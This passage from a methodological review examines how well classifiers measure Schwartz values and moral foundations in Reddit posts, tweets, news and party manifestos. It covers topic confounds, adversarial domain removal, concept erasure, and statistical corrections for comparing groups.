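| Benevolence | r/coparenting, r/Petloss, r/survivinginfidelity | Close relationships, often troubled ones |
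| Power | r/finance, r/dividends, r/geopolitics | Money and international politics |

All 30 communities listed for tradition are about religion, and at least six of them are for people who reject religion or have left one. The list includes no forums for folk music or family recipes, although Schwartz's definition of tradition also covers family and cultural customs. The dictionary had the same bias, as its tradition score closely followed the number of religion words. Because the classifier was built to detect the presence of a value, r/atheism's high relevance reflects what its members talk about, not whether they value tradition. It would be a mistake to read the ranking as a list of traditional communities.

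Another problem is that the lists for hedonism and stimulation are almost the same. By a count of the published names, 25 of the 30 communities appear on both, including r/cakedecorating, r/selfie and r/NailArt. Some overlap is expected because hedonism and stimulation are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, but r/cozy is among the top 30 for stimulation, the value of excitement, novelty and challenge. The communities on these two lists are mostly places where people post pictures and others admire them, and the classifier is probably responding to the enthusiasm.

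Borenstein and colleagues tested whether similar communities share values. They matched each subreddit with the one whose public description was most similar, and compared the pair's relevance and stance scores. The average similarity was 0.81, against 0.64 for random pairs. Matching by shared members also gave 0.81. They take this as confirmation that similar communities have similar values, which may be true, but subreddits with similar descriptions are also about similar subjects. A classifier that detected only topic would easily pass the test when subreddits are matched by description, and probably when they are matched by members, since people join several forums on subjects they like.

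### Opposing a value and complaining that it is missing

Stance separates some communities that share a subject. r/OrthodoxChristianity and r/Bible are among the communities most positive about tradition, and r/exmuslim is among the most negative. Supporters of monarchy write more positively about power and security than members of r/AbolishTheMonarchy do. Counting mentions could not have shown either difference.

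Other results are harder to believe. Along with r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, r/migraine has one of the most negative scores for stance towards hedonism. Borenstein and colleagues call the r/migraine result intuitive, and it is as a description of the posts, since people with migraines write about pain. But they surely value pleasure no less than other people do. The negative score comes from the forum's subject, a condition that takes pleasure away.

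The cause is in the definition of stance. The team told annotators to choose "negative" if a sentence violates the value or describes a situation where the value is "disregarded or broken". ValueNet's labels similarly record whether a situation promotes or hinders a value. One published example is a post by someone with Jehovah's Witness parents who has never had a birthday celebration, wants one this year and can't afford it. The classifier marked the post as negative towards hedonism. The situation is bad for hedonism, but the writer is in favour of hedonism. The same score therefore covers people who oppose a value and people who complain that it is missing, although such a complaint is usually a sign that they hold the value.

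This could explain several oddities in the team's comparisons of communities on controversial topics. Tradition is highly relevant in r/monarchism, but the stance towards it is negative. Monarchists seem more likely to complain about the decline of tradition than to dislike it. Even r/religion has a negative stance towards tradition. Earlier studies linked vegetarianism to universalism, which includes care for nature. Universalism is slightly more relevant in r/vegan than in r/carnivore, but r/carnivore has the more positive stance towards it. Vegans who write about cruelty to animals are describing a violation of universalism because they object to it. Borenstein and colleagues interpret their most prominent finding, that r/vegan has a very negative stance towards conformity, as a challenge to the status quo. But some of this negative stance may come from posts about other people's bad behaviour,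 since Schwartz's conformity includes not harming others.

Stance sometimes does not distinguish opposing communities. r/Feminism and r/MensRights are both extremely negative towards conformity. Universalism, benevolence and self-direction are also highly relevant to both. r/prochoice and r/prolife are both among the ten communities with scores closest to r/Feminism's. These similarities are not necessarily errors, because two sides can appeal to the same values but disagree about whom those values protect. No value score would distinguish them in that case.

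Tone seems to affect stance as well. The cryptocurrency forum r/AllCryptoBets is among the ten communities most positive towards power, stimulation, benevolence and universalism, although power lies opposite benevolence and universalism on Schwartz's circle. Promotional cheerfulness would explain this better than an unusual combination of values. Five of the ten communities most positive towards benevolence are about software: r/freebsd, r/Terraform, r/nextjs, r/NixOS and r/ansible. Since the stance average uses only relevant posts, a few thank-you messages could put a technical forum in the top ten.

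Even a perfect stance classifier would not show how people rank values against each other, which is what Schwartz's theory is about. Nearly everybody is for security, so a stance in favor of it doesn't show how highly someone ranks it. The only measure of degree here is relevance, which depends on the subject. Members of r/CombatFootage, for example, write about security because their subject is war. Comparing priorities would require the same people's posts on other subjects, or a classifier that ignores subject. Some researchers have tried to build one by training a classifier to discard information about where its text came from.

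### Checks by human readers

To check the relevance classifier, three of the study's authors ranked 50 groups of three Reddit sentences, five groups per value, by how strongly each sentence expressed that value. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.63 on average, and the classifier's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.51. Swapping two neighbouring sentences in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the classifier did about as well as if it had made one such swap in every group.

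Two annotators labelled stance in 200 sentences, 20 per value. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.47, and the classifier's F1 was 0.72. Agreement varied widely between values. Kappa was 0.77 for hedonism and stimulation, 0.26 for universalism and −0.27 for self-direction, which is worse than chance. A stance score for self-direction has no clear meaning if two people who know the definitions can't agree on it.

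These checks cover at most 350 sentences. Even if each came from a different subreddit, 97 per cent of the communities would have had no post checked. Some of the errors the team published involve misclassified disapproval or jokes. The stance classifier labelled "Crypto traders using the war to make money. This is a new low" as positive towards power. The relevance classifier gave a probability of more than 80 per cent that a question about which songs from an album people want to hear live expressed power.

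The checks also can't detect the problem with r/migraine, because the annotators used the same definition of stance. An annotator who followed the instructions would mark a post about a ruined birthday as negative, agreeing with the classifier. *Whose Values?* separately objects that this line of research assumes each text has one correct label, even though readers may reasonably differ.

### Checks against surveys

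The correlation of 0.55 across American states mentioned above comes from this study, which is a chapter of the thesis *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*. It is the correlation between the relevance of tradition in the states' subreddits and a survey of conservative ideology. With a survey of how religious each state is, the correlation was 0.63. Both are respectable results for forum posts, but they use relevance and not stance, so a resident of Alabama who complains about the local churches raises the state's tradition score as much as one who praises them. The correlations could arise just because people in religious states write more about religion.

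The comparison between countries was a harder test because it covered all ten values. Borenstein and colleagues took up to 4,000 posts and comments from the subreddits of each of 32 countries, machine-translated them into English and compared the scores with the results of Schwartz's questionnaire. The correlations averaged −0.03 and ranged from −0.31 for benevolence to 0.22 for tradition, but with 32 countries even the extremes could be chance. Translation may have added errors, and Reddit's users are not typical of their countries, so the weak correlations may not be entirely due to the classifiers. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use online behaviour as a direct stand-in for offline values without further qualitative study.

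## Training a moral classifier to ignore where its text came from

The classifier behind the Reddit rankings gave r/atheism and r/Catholicism similarly high relevance scores for tradition because both discuss religion. One possible fix is to train a classifier that can't use the subject of a text.

Such training should prevent a classifier from relying on topic, as the rule in this invented example does. A researcher has 100 texts about religion, of which 80 express tradition, and 100 about sport, of which 10 do. A rule that answers "yes" to every religious text and "no" to every sports text uses only the topic, yet it is right about 80 of the religious texts and 90 of the sports texts, or 85 per cent of the total. On a new collection in which half the texts on each topic express tradition, the same rule is right only 50 per cent of the time. Testing it on more texts from the first collection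 would not have revealed the problem, because it would have scored about 85 per cent on them too.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests whether classifiers can tell moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. Two classifiers that used only word frequencies scored 100 per cent on questions built from the templates in their training data, but only 50 and 44 per cent on rewritten questions. A classifier that used a language model's internal activations scored 59 per cent on the rewritten questions. A hand-made list of keywords scored 75 per cent, because some of the keywords were still in the rewritten questions.

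### Accuracy on unfamiliar topics

Most of the tests below use moral foundations instead of Schwartz values. One reason is that the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 35,108 tweets on seven topics, all labelled with the same scheme. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet with the virtues and vices of the five foundations, or as non-moral. The topics differ greatly in which values they express, as religion and sport do in the invented example. Care appears in 20 per cent of the tweets about Hurricane Sandy and in 0.2 per cent of those from a collection of hate speech.

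Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, trained BERT on six of the topics and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they also trained it on the seventh topic alone. The table gives F1 scores weighted by how common each label is. The last column is the score for labelling every tweet non-moral.

| Test topic | Trained on the other six | Trained on the same topic | Always "non-moral" |
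|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Baltimore protests | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Hate speech | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2016 election | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| MeToo | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| **Average** | **0.65** | **0.73** | **0.46** |

The classifier lost accuracy on every new topic, and on two of them it did worse than labelling every text non-moral. On new topics, 40 per cent of its errors were labels that no annotator agreed with, compared with 20 per cent on topics it had trained on, so the additional errors were not just borderline cases. Training on a single topic and testing on the other six gave an average F1 of only 0.53.

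The loss is smaller than it looks, however. If every label counts equally, the averages in the first two columns are 0.45 and 0.47, probably because six topics contain more examples of the rare labels than one does. The loss also depends on which source is used for training and which for testing. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) found that F1 fell by 14.9 per cent when classifiers trained on tweets were tested on Reddit posts, but by only 1.5 per cent in the other direction.

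If varied training data helps, the simplest remedy is to add more variety. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier, Mformer, on 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from news articles. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random text with a given moral foundation above a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. On held-back texts from the same three sources, Mformer's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for each foundation. They also tested it on four datasets from other sources. Its AUC was 0.81 to 0.86 on arguments from debating sites, but only 0.65 to 0.75 on moral rules of thumb drawn from chatbot conversations.

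Such a drop on a new dataset can come from a shortcut, such as topic, that no longer works, from unfamiliar wording or from bad labels, and the score alone doesn't show which. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the labels on the rules of thumb are unreliable. Even on news sentences, which were in its training data, Mformer scored only 0.71 to 0.75.

### How the data fusion framework works

Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, tried to remove the differences between datasets instead of only adding variety. Their system, DAMF, has a shared encoder and two classifiers with opposing effects on it.

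The encoder is BERT, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers. A further layer transforms the vector slightly. The moral classifier uses the transformed vector to give ten yes/no answers, one for each virtue and vice. The domain classifier uses the same transformed vector to predict which dataset the text came from. Good predictions mean the vector contains information about the dataset, so training changes the encoder to make those predictions worse.

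The change happens through a gradient reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the domain classifier. A network normally learns by calculating how a small change in each of its weights would alter the error (the gradient), and then moving each weight in the direction that lowers the error. *On the Benefits of Attribute-Driven Graph Domain Adaptation* (2025), which uses the same layer for a different task, defines it by two rules:

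going forward: Q(x) = x

going back: dQ/dx = −λI

The layer passes the vector on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λI on its way back to the encoder, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an encoder weight is 0.50, the gradient of the domain classifier's error is −2 and the step size is 0.1. Ordinary training would move the weight to 0.50 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70, which makes the dataset easier to identify. With λ = 0.5, the gradient becomes +1 and the weight moves to 0.40, which makes the dataset harder to identify. The domain classifier is still trained in the ordinary way, so it keeps learning to use any remaining traces of the dataset.

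An encoder could satisfy this requirement by giving every text the same vector, which would be useless. DAMF therefore has two safeguards. One penalises the extra layer for changing the vector much. The other requires that a small network can reconstruct BERT's original vector from the new one. The full loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = L(moral) − λ₁ L(domain) + λ₂ L(reconstruction) + λ₃ L(transformation).

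The minus sign is for the encoder, which does better when the domain classifier does worse. The weights λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of the safeguards, and Guo and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 for the first and from 0.01 to 10 for the second, as well as leaving out the extra layer. The adversary's weight, λ₁, is zero for the first 15 of 60 passes through the data, so that the system can learn the moral labels first. It then follows

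λ₁ = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−γp)) − 1,

where p rises from 0 to 0.75 over the remaining passes. With the three values of γ that they tried (0.1, 1 and 10), λ₁ ends at about 0.04, 0.36 or 1.

L(moral) also includes class weights, which are unrelated to the adversary. Most texts lack any given foundation, so a classifier can do well by nearly always predicting "no". To counter this, DAMF multiplies the loss on each positive example by the number of negative examples divided by the number of positive ones. If one text in twenty expresses purity, the loss on those texts is multiplied by 19.

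Guo and colleagues also train the system on texts from the target dataset, the one they use for testing. These texts go through the domain classifier without moral labels. DAMF can therefore adapt to a new collection before anyone has annotated it, but it needs retraining for each one.

### How much the adversary contributes

Guo and colleagues used four datasets: the Twitter corpus without its MeToo tweets, tweets about COVID-19, tweets by members of the US Congress, and passages from news articles. They trained on one or more datasets and tested on another, in 28 combinations. The table shows F1 scores for some of these combinations. The word-list method needs no training and compares each text's word vectors with those of a moral dictionary.

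| Training data | Test data | Word-list method | Ordinary BERT | Adversary only | Adversary and class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | Twitter corpus | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Other three | Twitter corpus | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| COVID | Congress | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| News | Congress | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Other three | Congress | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
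| Other three | COVID | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Other three | News | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| **Average of all 28** | | **0.30** | **0.28** | **0.31** | **0.37** |

The full system beat ordinary BERT in all 28 combinations. However, the class weights contributed more to the improvement than the adversary did in 22 of them, and about twice as much on average.

Even the small gain credited to the adversary probably comes partly from other differences between DAMF and BERT, such as DAMF's longer training. In 11 of the 28 combinations, Guo and colleagues chose the lowest γ, so λ₁ never exceeded 0.04 and the adversary was almost switched off. The "adversary only" version still improved on BERT by about 0.03 in those combinations, as much as in the other 17.

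The class weights produce many false positives, which F1 only partly reflects. Guo and colleagues describe a system that trained on COVID tweets and then labelled 370 tweets from Congress, of which 36 expressed authority. With class weights it found 35 of them, but only 12 per cent of the tweets it marked actually expressed authority, so it must have marked about 290. Yet F1 for authority rose from 0.16 to 0.21. A researcher who used these labels to measure how often politicians appeal to authority would get nearly 80 per cent, when the correct figure is about 10.

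A fairer test would compare models with and without the adversary, using class weights in both. Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) did this with a similar design in *MoralBERT*, training on Twitter and Reddit and testing on 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. The adversary raised the average F1 from 0.22 to 0.24, which is within the margin of error, and they call the improvements on new platforms marginal. GPT-4 scored 0.25 with no training on the task. *Automatic Detection of Moral Values in Music Lyrics* (2024) extends the same technique to songs.

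More recent classifiers have improved by other means. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) compared several on five datasets that none of them had trained on. MoralBERT, trained only on tweets, had an average F1 of 0.36, and Mformer, trained on three sources, had 0.44. The paper's own classifier averaged 0.51. It learned partly from passages that people had marked as the reason for a label, so its training pointed it to the relevant words instead of hiding irrelevant information. *MoVa* (2025), a method for prompting a language model, also averaged 0.51, with no training on the task.

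### A dataset is more than a topic

DAMF treats each dataset as one domain, so the Twitter corpus counts as a single domain even though the version Guo and colleagues used covers six topics. Training therefore does not push the encoder to discard the differences between tweets about hurricanes and tweets about protests, and the moral classifier can learn that tweets about hurricanes usually express care. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating each topic as a separate domain in future work.

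A dataset label also covers much more than topic. The news passages differ from the tweets in subject, length and formality. The labelling also differed, since a crowd of 557 annotators highlighted passages in whole articles while a few trained people judged individual tweets. A successful adversary removes some of everything that helps to identify the dataset, and researchers can't tell afterwards how much of what it removed was topic and how much was style. To make a classifier ignore formality specifically, they would need texts labelled for formality, preferably on the same topics.

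DAMF ignores a text's source less completely than its design suggests, for two further reasons. First, the moral classifier receives the name of the dataset as an extra input, so it can still learn that some datasets contain more care than others. Second, even if the domain classifier fails during training, a new classifier trained later on the same vectors may still recover the source. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that researchers later judged early adversarial methods unsuccessful at removing concepts. Many have since aimed only to stop linear classifiers (those that use a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector) from recovering the concept.

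### Erasing a concept, or adjusting the comparison

Concept erasure pursues this goal without retraining the encoder. One method, LEACE, takes finished vectors X and labels C for the unwanted feature, and finds the matrix P that

minimises the average of ‖PX − X‖², subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0.

LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible while removing every linear correlation with the label. If there are two sources, their average vectors become identical. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied LEACE to collections of documents from different sources or in different languages. One test used summaries of the same Swiss court cases in German and Italian. For one model, the nearest vector to a summary was its counterpart in the other language 18 per cent of the time before the language was erased and 83 per cent of the time afterwards.

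This result is much better than anything the adversary achieved with moral labels, but the task was easier. The summaries in different languages covered the same cases, so language was mostly unrelated to content. Fan and colleagues warn that when content and source are related, erasure can distort the content too. Erasure also requires a label for every feature to be removed. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes protection against more complex classifiers as largely an open problem.

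*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) does the reverse for morality, keeping the moral part of the vectors and discarding the rest. It uses a simple classifier for each moral foundation, based on a direction in a language model's activations. When classifiers trained on short statements were applied to stories about dilemmas, those for care and fairness worked well, but those for authority and loyalty were close to guessing. The directions still worked in the stories, but the change of register had shifted all the scores, so the thresholds between "yes" and "no" were wrong. Keeping only the five moral dimensions removed the separation between statements and dilemmas. If this holds more widely, some classifiers that seem to fail on a new register may only need a new threshold.

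Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts the comparison between groups. For example, one forum might have 80 posts about religion and 20 about sport, and a second forum the reverse. If 80 per cent of the religious posts and 10 per cent of the sports posts in each forum express tradition, the overall share is 66 per cent in the first forum and 24 per cent in the second, even though members of both express tradition equally often on each topic. Matching removes this difference by pairing each post with one on the same topic from the other forum and comparing only within pairs. When the topics are unlabelled, researchers can pair posts with similar embeddings (vectors like BERT's) or include the embeddings in a statistical correction.

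Matching fails if the forums have no topics in common. It also can't make up for a bad classifier. One that detects only topic gives both posts in every pair the same score, so the matched difference is always zero, even if one forum praises tradition and the other mocks it. Embeddings also contain traces of values as well as topics, so the closest posts may match partly because they express the same values, and pairing them would hide a real difference between the forums.

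### When topic and value belong together

The main objection to all these methods is that topic and value can be related in reality, in which case removing one damages the other. Suppose a vector for the invented texts about religion and sport contains no information about topic. Any classifier that uses it must label the same share of religious texts as of sports texts as expressing tradition. If that share is 40 per cent, the classifier misses at least 40 of the 80 religious texts that express tradition and wrongly marks at least 30 sports texts, which makes at least 70 errors in 200. Any share between 10 and 80 per cent gives the same minimum, and shares outside that range give more errors. The best possible accuracy is therefore 65 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the crude rule. An adversary would penalise even a classifier that recognised tradition perfectly, because its answers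 would help to identify the topic.

The setting can also determine what the words mean. Liscio and colleagues point out that safety involves seat belts in a discussion of driving, and masks in a discussion of COVID-19. *What does a text classifier learn about morality* (2023) treats the source of the training data as the context that shapes moral expression, and predicts that protest tweets from Iran will express morality differently from tweets tagged #prolife. Guo and colleagues print a COVID tweet that reads "Stay home stay safe", for which the correct label is care. The same words in an advertisement for burglar alarms would express security, if they expressed any value. A classifier that could not distinguish the two settings would have to label both texts the same way.

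One reply is to balance the data before training. From the 200 invented texts, a researcher could keep 20 religious texts that express tradition and 20 that don't, plus 10 sports texts of each kind. Topic would then be useless for predicting tradition, so a classifier could ignore it without losing accuracy. But this discards 140 texts. The researcher could instead keep them all and give the rare combinations more weight, so that each of the 10 sports texts that express tradition counts five times and each of the 80 religious ones counts 0.625 times. The classifier may then learn the peculiarities of those 10 texts. Weighting can also help with real data, though for a somewhat different purpose. Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, weighted training examples to adapt a classifier to new social movements on Twitter, and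 improved its performance by up to 12.1 per cent.

A second reply is to weaken the requirement to conditional invariance, under which topic must be unpredictable only among texts with the same value label. Religious texts that express tradition should score about the same as sports texts that express it, and religious texts that don't should score about the same as sports texts that don't. The perfect classifier meets this condition and the topic-only rule fails it, as they should.

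Researchers in algorithmic fairness make the same distinction. Demographic parity requires a classifier to assign a label equally often in two groups, while equalised odds requires equal rates of correct detection and false alarm. Naranbat and colleagues measured both for classifiers of tweets and Reddit comments. For authority, the gap in demographic parity was 0.22 to 0.23, which could simply mean that people discuss authority more on one platform. The gap in equalised odds was 0.40 to 0.41, which a difference in frequency can't explain. Either the classifiers work differently on the two platforms or the annotators labelled the two sets of posts differently.

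Both replies require value labels from every domain, which DAMF was designed not to need. A small number of labels may be enough, though. Liscio and colleagues trained a classifier on six topics, then trained it further on 10 per cent of the tweets about a seventh, around 500 tweets. It then did about as well on the seventh topic as a classifier trained from the start on 90 per cent of that topic's tweets. The extra training made it somewhat worse on the original six topics, and the loss grew with the amount of new data. When they trained on all seven topics together, the classifier did well on the new topic without getting worse on the old ones.

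## Comparing genres and languages with the ValueEval'24 detector

A small number of labelled texts can help to adapt a classifier to a new subject. They can also show whether its errors distort a comparison between groups, for example whether party manifestos appeal to different values from the news. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a mediocre classifier whose errors balance out can give a better comparison than a more accurate one that makes most of its errors in one group. Testing a comparison requires texts from several groups that experts have already labelled for values.

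### News and manifestos in nine languages

ValuesML, a 2023–2024 project of the European Commission's research centre, produced such a collection. It contains 2,354 news articles and 294 manifesto excerpts, 74,231 sentences in all, in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (*ValuesML*, 2026) recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values to mark passages that express any of the nineteen Schwartz values. Curators then settled disagreements, usually keeping only a sentence's dominant value. Each language had its own team, but all the teams used the same guidelines and practised on the same speech.

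Even these experts found the task hard. Before curation, their agreement on the nineteen values was 0.486 by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Agreement ranged from 0.340 in the German team to 0.680 in the Greek one. These figures may overstate agreement, because they cover only passages that two annotators marked with at least half the words in common. If one annotator marked a passage and another saw no value in it, the disagreement didn't count.

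The annotators also recorded whether a text presents a value as attained or constrained. With these labels, unlike with the Reddit stance scores, a complaint that a value is missing doesn't count as opposition to it.

The values expressed in these texts depend heavily on the setting. Societal security is the most frequent value, followed by achievement and obedience to rules, while hedonism, humility and tradition are the rarest. Manifestos generally express more values than news does, especially concern for other people and for nature. Security is the only value that the texts present more often as constrained than as attained, perhaps because politicians and journalists write about threats. Tradition and hedonism are far apart on Schwartz's circle, but they appear in the same sentence 2.4 times as often as expected by chance. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest this comes from passages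 about festivals, which mention both customs and enjoyment.

Most news expresses few values, so each team's leader picked articles that looked "value-laden". As a result, none of these rates describes news in general. The topics also differ between languages. Energy is the subject of 88 of the 299 Turkish articles but only 1 of the 221 German ones.

Scharfbillig and colleagues also report that parties' value profiles fit their ideologies. For example, liberal parties score highest on self-direction and conservative parties on tradition. The researchers offer this as tentative support for the experts' labels, but the scores come from a classifier trained on those labels. The result therefore depends on whether the classifier's scores can be used to compare groups correctly.

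That classifier won ValueEval'24, a 2024 competition to detect the values in each sentence of the corpus. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the competition's web page, warns in its definition of power over resources that words such as "budgets" and "costs" are not enough by themselves. They count only if they are an essential part of the sentence and of the reasoning behind a decision. The classifier's average F1 over the nineteen values was 0.39, against 0.06 for random guessing. It scored highest on protecting nature (0.63) and lowest on humility (0).

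### One difference, measured three ways

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested a detector that performed about as well as the best entries that used the competition's English translation. It averages the outputs of three classifiers based on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. They compared its counts with the experts' labels on 14,569 sentences held out of training. They counted a value as present whether it was attained or constrained, so the study does not measure stance.

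The experts found stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, in 6.9 per cent of manifesto sentences and 2.1 per cent of news sentences, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Set to maximise F1, the detector gave a difference of 8.5 points. Gemma-2-9B, the best of the four small language models tested, labelled 1.7 per cent of manifesto sentences and 4.9 per cent of news sentences as stimulation. A researcher who relied on it would have concluded that journalists appeal to novelty more than parties do.

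### How equal errors shrink a difference

If a detector makes errors at the same rates in two groups, the groups look more alike than they are. In Yeste and Rosso's example, 14 per cent of manifesto sentences and 6 per cent of news sentences express a value, a difference of 8 points. The detector finds half of the sentences that express it, so its true positive rate (tpr) is 0.50. It also wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other sentences, so its false positive rate (fpr) is 0.05. It therefore marks

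manifestos: 0.50 × 14 + 0.05 × 86 = 7.0 + 4.3 = 11.3 per cent

news: 0.50 × 6 + 0.05 × 94 = 3.0 + 4.7 = 7.7 per cent

The average of the two counts, 9.5 per cent, is close to the correct 10 per cent, but the difference between them is 3.6 points instead of the correct 8. Manifestos contain more sentences that the detector can miss, and news contains more that it can wrongly mark, so both kinds of error reduce the difference.

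In general, if π is the true share of sentences that express the value in a group, the detector marks a share of

tpr × π + fpr × (1 − π) = fpr + (tpr − fpr) × π.

The first term on the right is the same for both groups, so it disappears when one count is subtracted from the other:

measured difference = (tpr − fpr) × true difference.

In the example, this is 0.45 × 8 = 3.6, however much text the researcher collects. As long as tpr is higher than fpr, equal errors can hide a real difference but can't, on average, create a false one or reverse its direction.

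### How unequal errors create one

When error rates differ between groups, the false positives no longer cancel out in the comparison. For universalism–concern, the value of equality and justice for all people, the detector wrongly marked 8.1 per cent of manifesto sentences that lacked the value, compared with 2.8 per cent of news sentences that lacked it. It also found 55 per cent of the manifesto sentences that had the value, compared with 41 per cent in news. If 10 per cent of sentences in each genre expressed the value, the detector would mark 12.8 per cent of manifesto sentences and 6.6 per cent of news sentences at these error rates, a difference of about 6 percentage points even though the true rates are equal.

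Across the nineteen values, the more typical a value was of manifestos, the more often the detector wrongly marked it there (rank correlation 0.78). We would expect this if the detector had partly learned to recognise manifestos by their topics or promises and to assume the values that usually go with them. Some of the apparent errors may also be secondary values that the curators dropped.

Naranbat and colleagues found a gap of this kind in equalised odds between Twitter and Reddit. A researcher who used their classifiers to compare values on the two platforms therefore could not assume that the measured differences were just smaller than the real ones.

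### Setting the threshold

The detector gives each sentence a probability for each value, and a threshold turns the probability into a yes or no. At the competition's threshold of 0.5, the detector finds 39 per cent fewer value mentions than the experts did. Many entrants instead choose the threshold that gives the best average F1, at which the detector finds 28 per cent more than the experts. F1 doesn't count sentences correctly left unmarked, so marking generously improves the score when a value is rare. The best threshold for F1 was between 0.23 and 0.29, and only about one in five sentences with probabilities in that range expressed the value.

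Yeste and Rosso recommend setting each value's threshold so that the detector marks the value as often as annotators did in a separate labelled sample. For example, if annotators found a value in 500 of 10,000 sentences, the threshold goes just below the detector's 500th-highest probability for that value. False positives and missed sentences then cancel out in the total, which came within 1 per cent of the experts' total on the test texts. The average F1 was 0.336 with these thresholds and 0.335 with the threshold that overcounts by 28 per cent, so the two would rank about equally in a competition scored by F1.

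Getting the total right was easier than it sounds, though, because the test texts closely resembled the labelled sample. Reusing the annotators' percentages without a detector was nearly as accurate, with an average error of 0.27 points per value, compared with 0.21 for the detector. The detector's totals for individual languages were wrong by 16.5 per cent on average and by up to 45 per cent.

### Correcting the differences

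The table compares these thresholds with other ways of counting. A size of 1 means differences keep their size on average, and 0.5 means they are halved. The last column covers 126 differences between languages that were statistically significant in the experts' labels, out of 684 comparisons (36 pairs of languages for each of nineteen values).

| Method | Total, relative to experts' | Size of genre differences | Size of language differences | Significant language differences found |
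|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 42% |
| Threshold with best F1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 52% |
| Thresholds matched to annotators | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 49% |
| Calibrated averages | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 58% |
| Adjusted counts | 1.04 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 37% |
| Adjusted counts, most inflated version | 0.98 | 3.90 | 2.02 | 45% |
| Annotated sample alone | 1.00 | – | – | 74% |
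| Prediction-powered inference | 1.00 | – | – | 86% |

With matched thresholds, the measured differences between manifestos and news were nearly the right size, but only because extra false positives in manifestos offset the shrinkage, which might not happen in another corpus. The errors did not cancel between languages, where the measured differences were about 40 per cent too small. None of the detector's significant differences had the wrong sign under any threshold.

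Calibrated averages don't require a threshold. Yeste and Rosso first adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, about 30 per cent of the sentences given a probability of 0.3 express the value. They then averaged the probabilities in each group. This gives an accurate total, but the average for a single genre may be wrong because about 90 per cent of the sentences used for the adjustment came from news. Among sentences given 0.3, the true share might be 29 per cent in news and 40 per cent in manifestos, which would make the average too low for manifestos. The method detected eight of the nine significant genre differences but also produced five false positives.

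Adjusted counts reverse the shrinkage formula by subtracting fpr from each count and dividing the result by tpr − fpr. In the worked example, this turns 11.3 per cent back into 14 and 7.7 back into 6. The correction fails if the error rates differ between genres. If fpr is 0.10 in manifestos and still 0.05 in news, the detector marks 15.6 per cent of manifesto sentences and 7.7 per cent of news sentences. The difference of 7.9 points is close to the true 8 only by coincidence. A researcher who measured the error rates on a mostly news sample would divide it by about 0.45 and get 17.6 points. In the real data, adjusted counts likewise inflated genre differences by between 2.6 and 3.9 times, and a difference of 10.2 points for universalism–concern became 30.4.

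Measuring the error rates separately in each genre removed this bias on average, but the estimates were so noisy that the method detected none of the nine significant genre differences.

A simpler correction is to measure the shrinkage on labelled texts and divide every difference by it. This brought the size of language differences from 0.58 to 0.90 and made the significant ones more accurate, but it also magnified the noise in the small ones. The shrinkage measured for one kind of comparison can't be used for another. When Yeste and Rosso corrected the genre differences with the shrinkage measured between languages, the results were almost 50 per cent too large.

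### Prediction-powered inference

The most successful methods use annotated texts from each group to correct that group's own estimate. Prediction-powered inference does this by adding the detector's average error on those texts:

estimate = detector's share in new texts + (annotators' share − detector's share) in annotated texts.

For example, suppose the detector finds a value in 11.3 per cent of new Dutch sentences. Suppose also that in a sample of annotated Dutch texts, the annotators found it in 13 per cent of sentences and the detector in 10.5 per cent. Adding the 2.5-point difference to the new result gives an estimate of 13.8 per cent. Each language gets its own correction, so the detector's errors don't have to be the same across languages. But the correction will be wrong if the annotated sample doesn't resemble the new texts.

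Yeste and Rosso applied this correction to the calibrated averages and found 86 per cent of the significant language differences, compared with 49 per cent for counts with matched thresholds. The average error over all language differences fell from 1.29 points to 0.94. Adjusting the probabilities separately for each language worked about as well.

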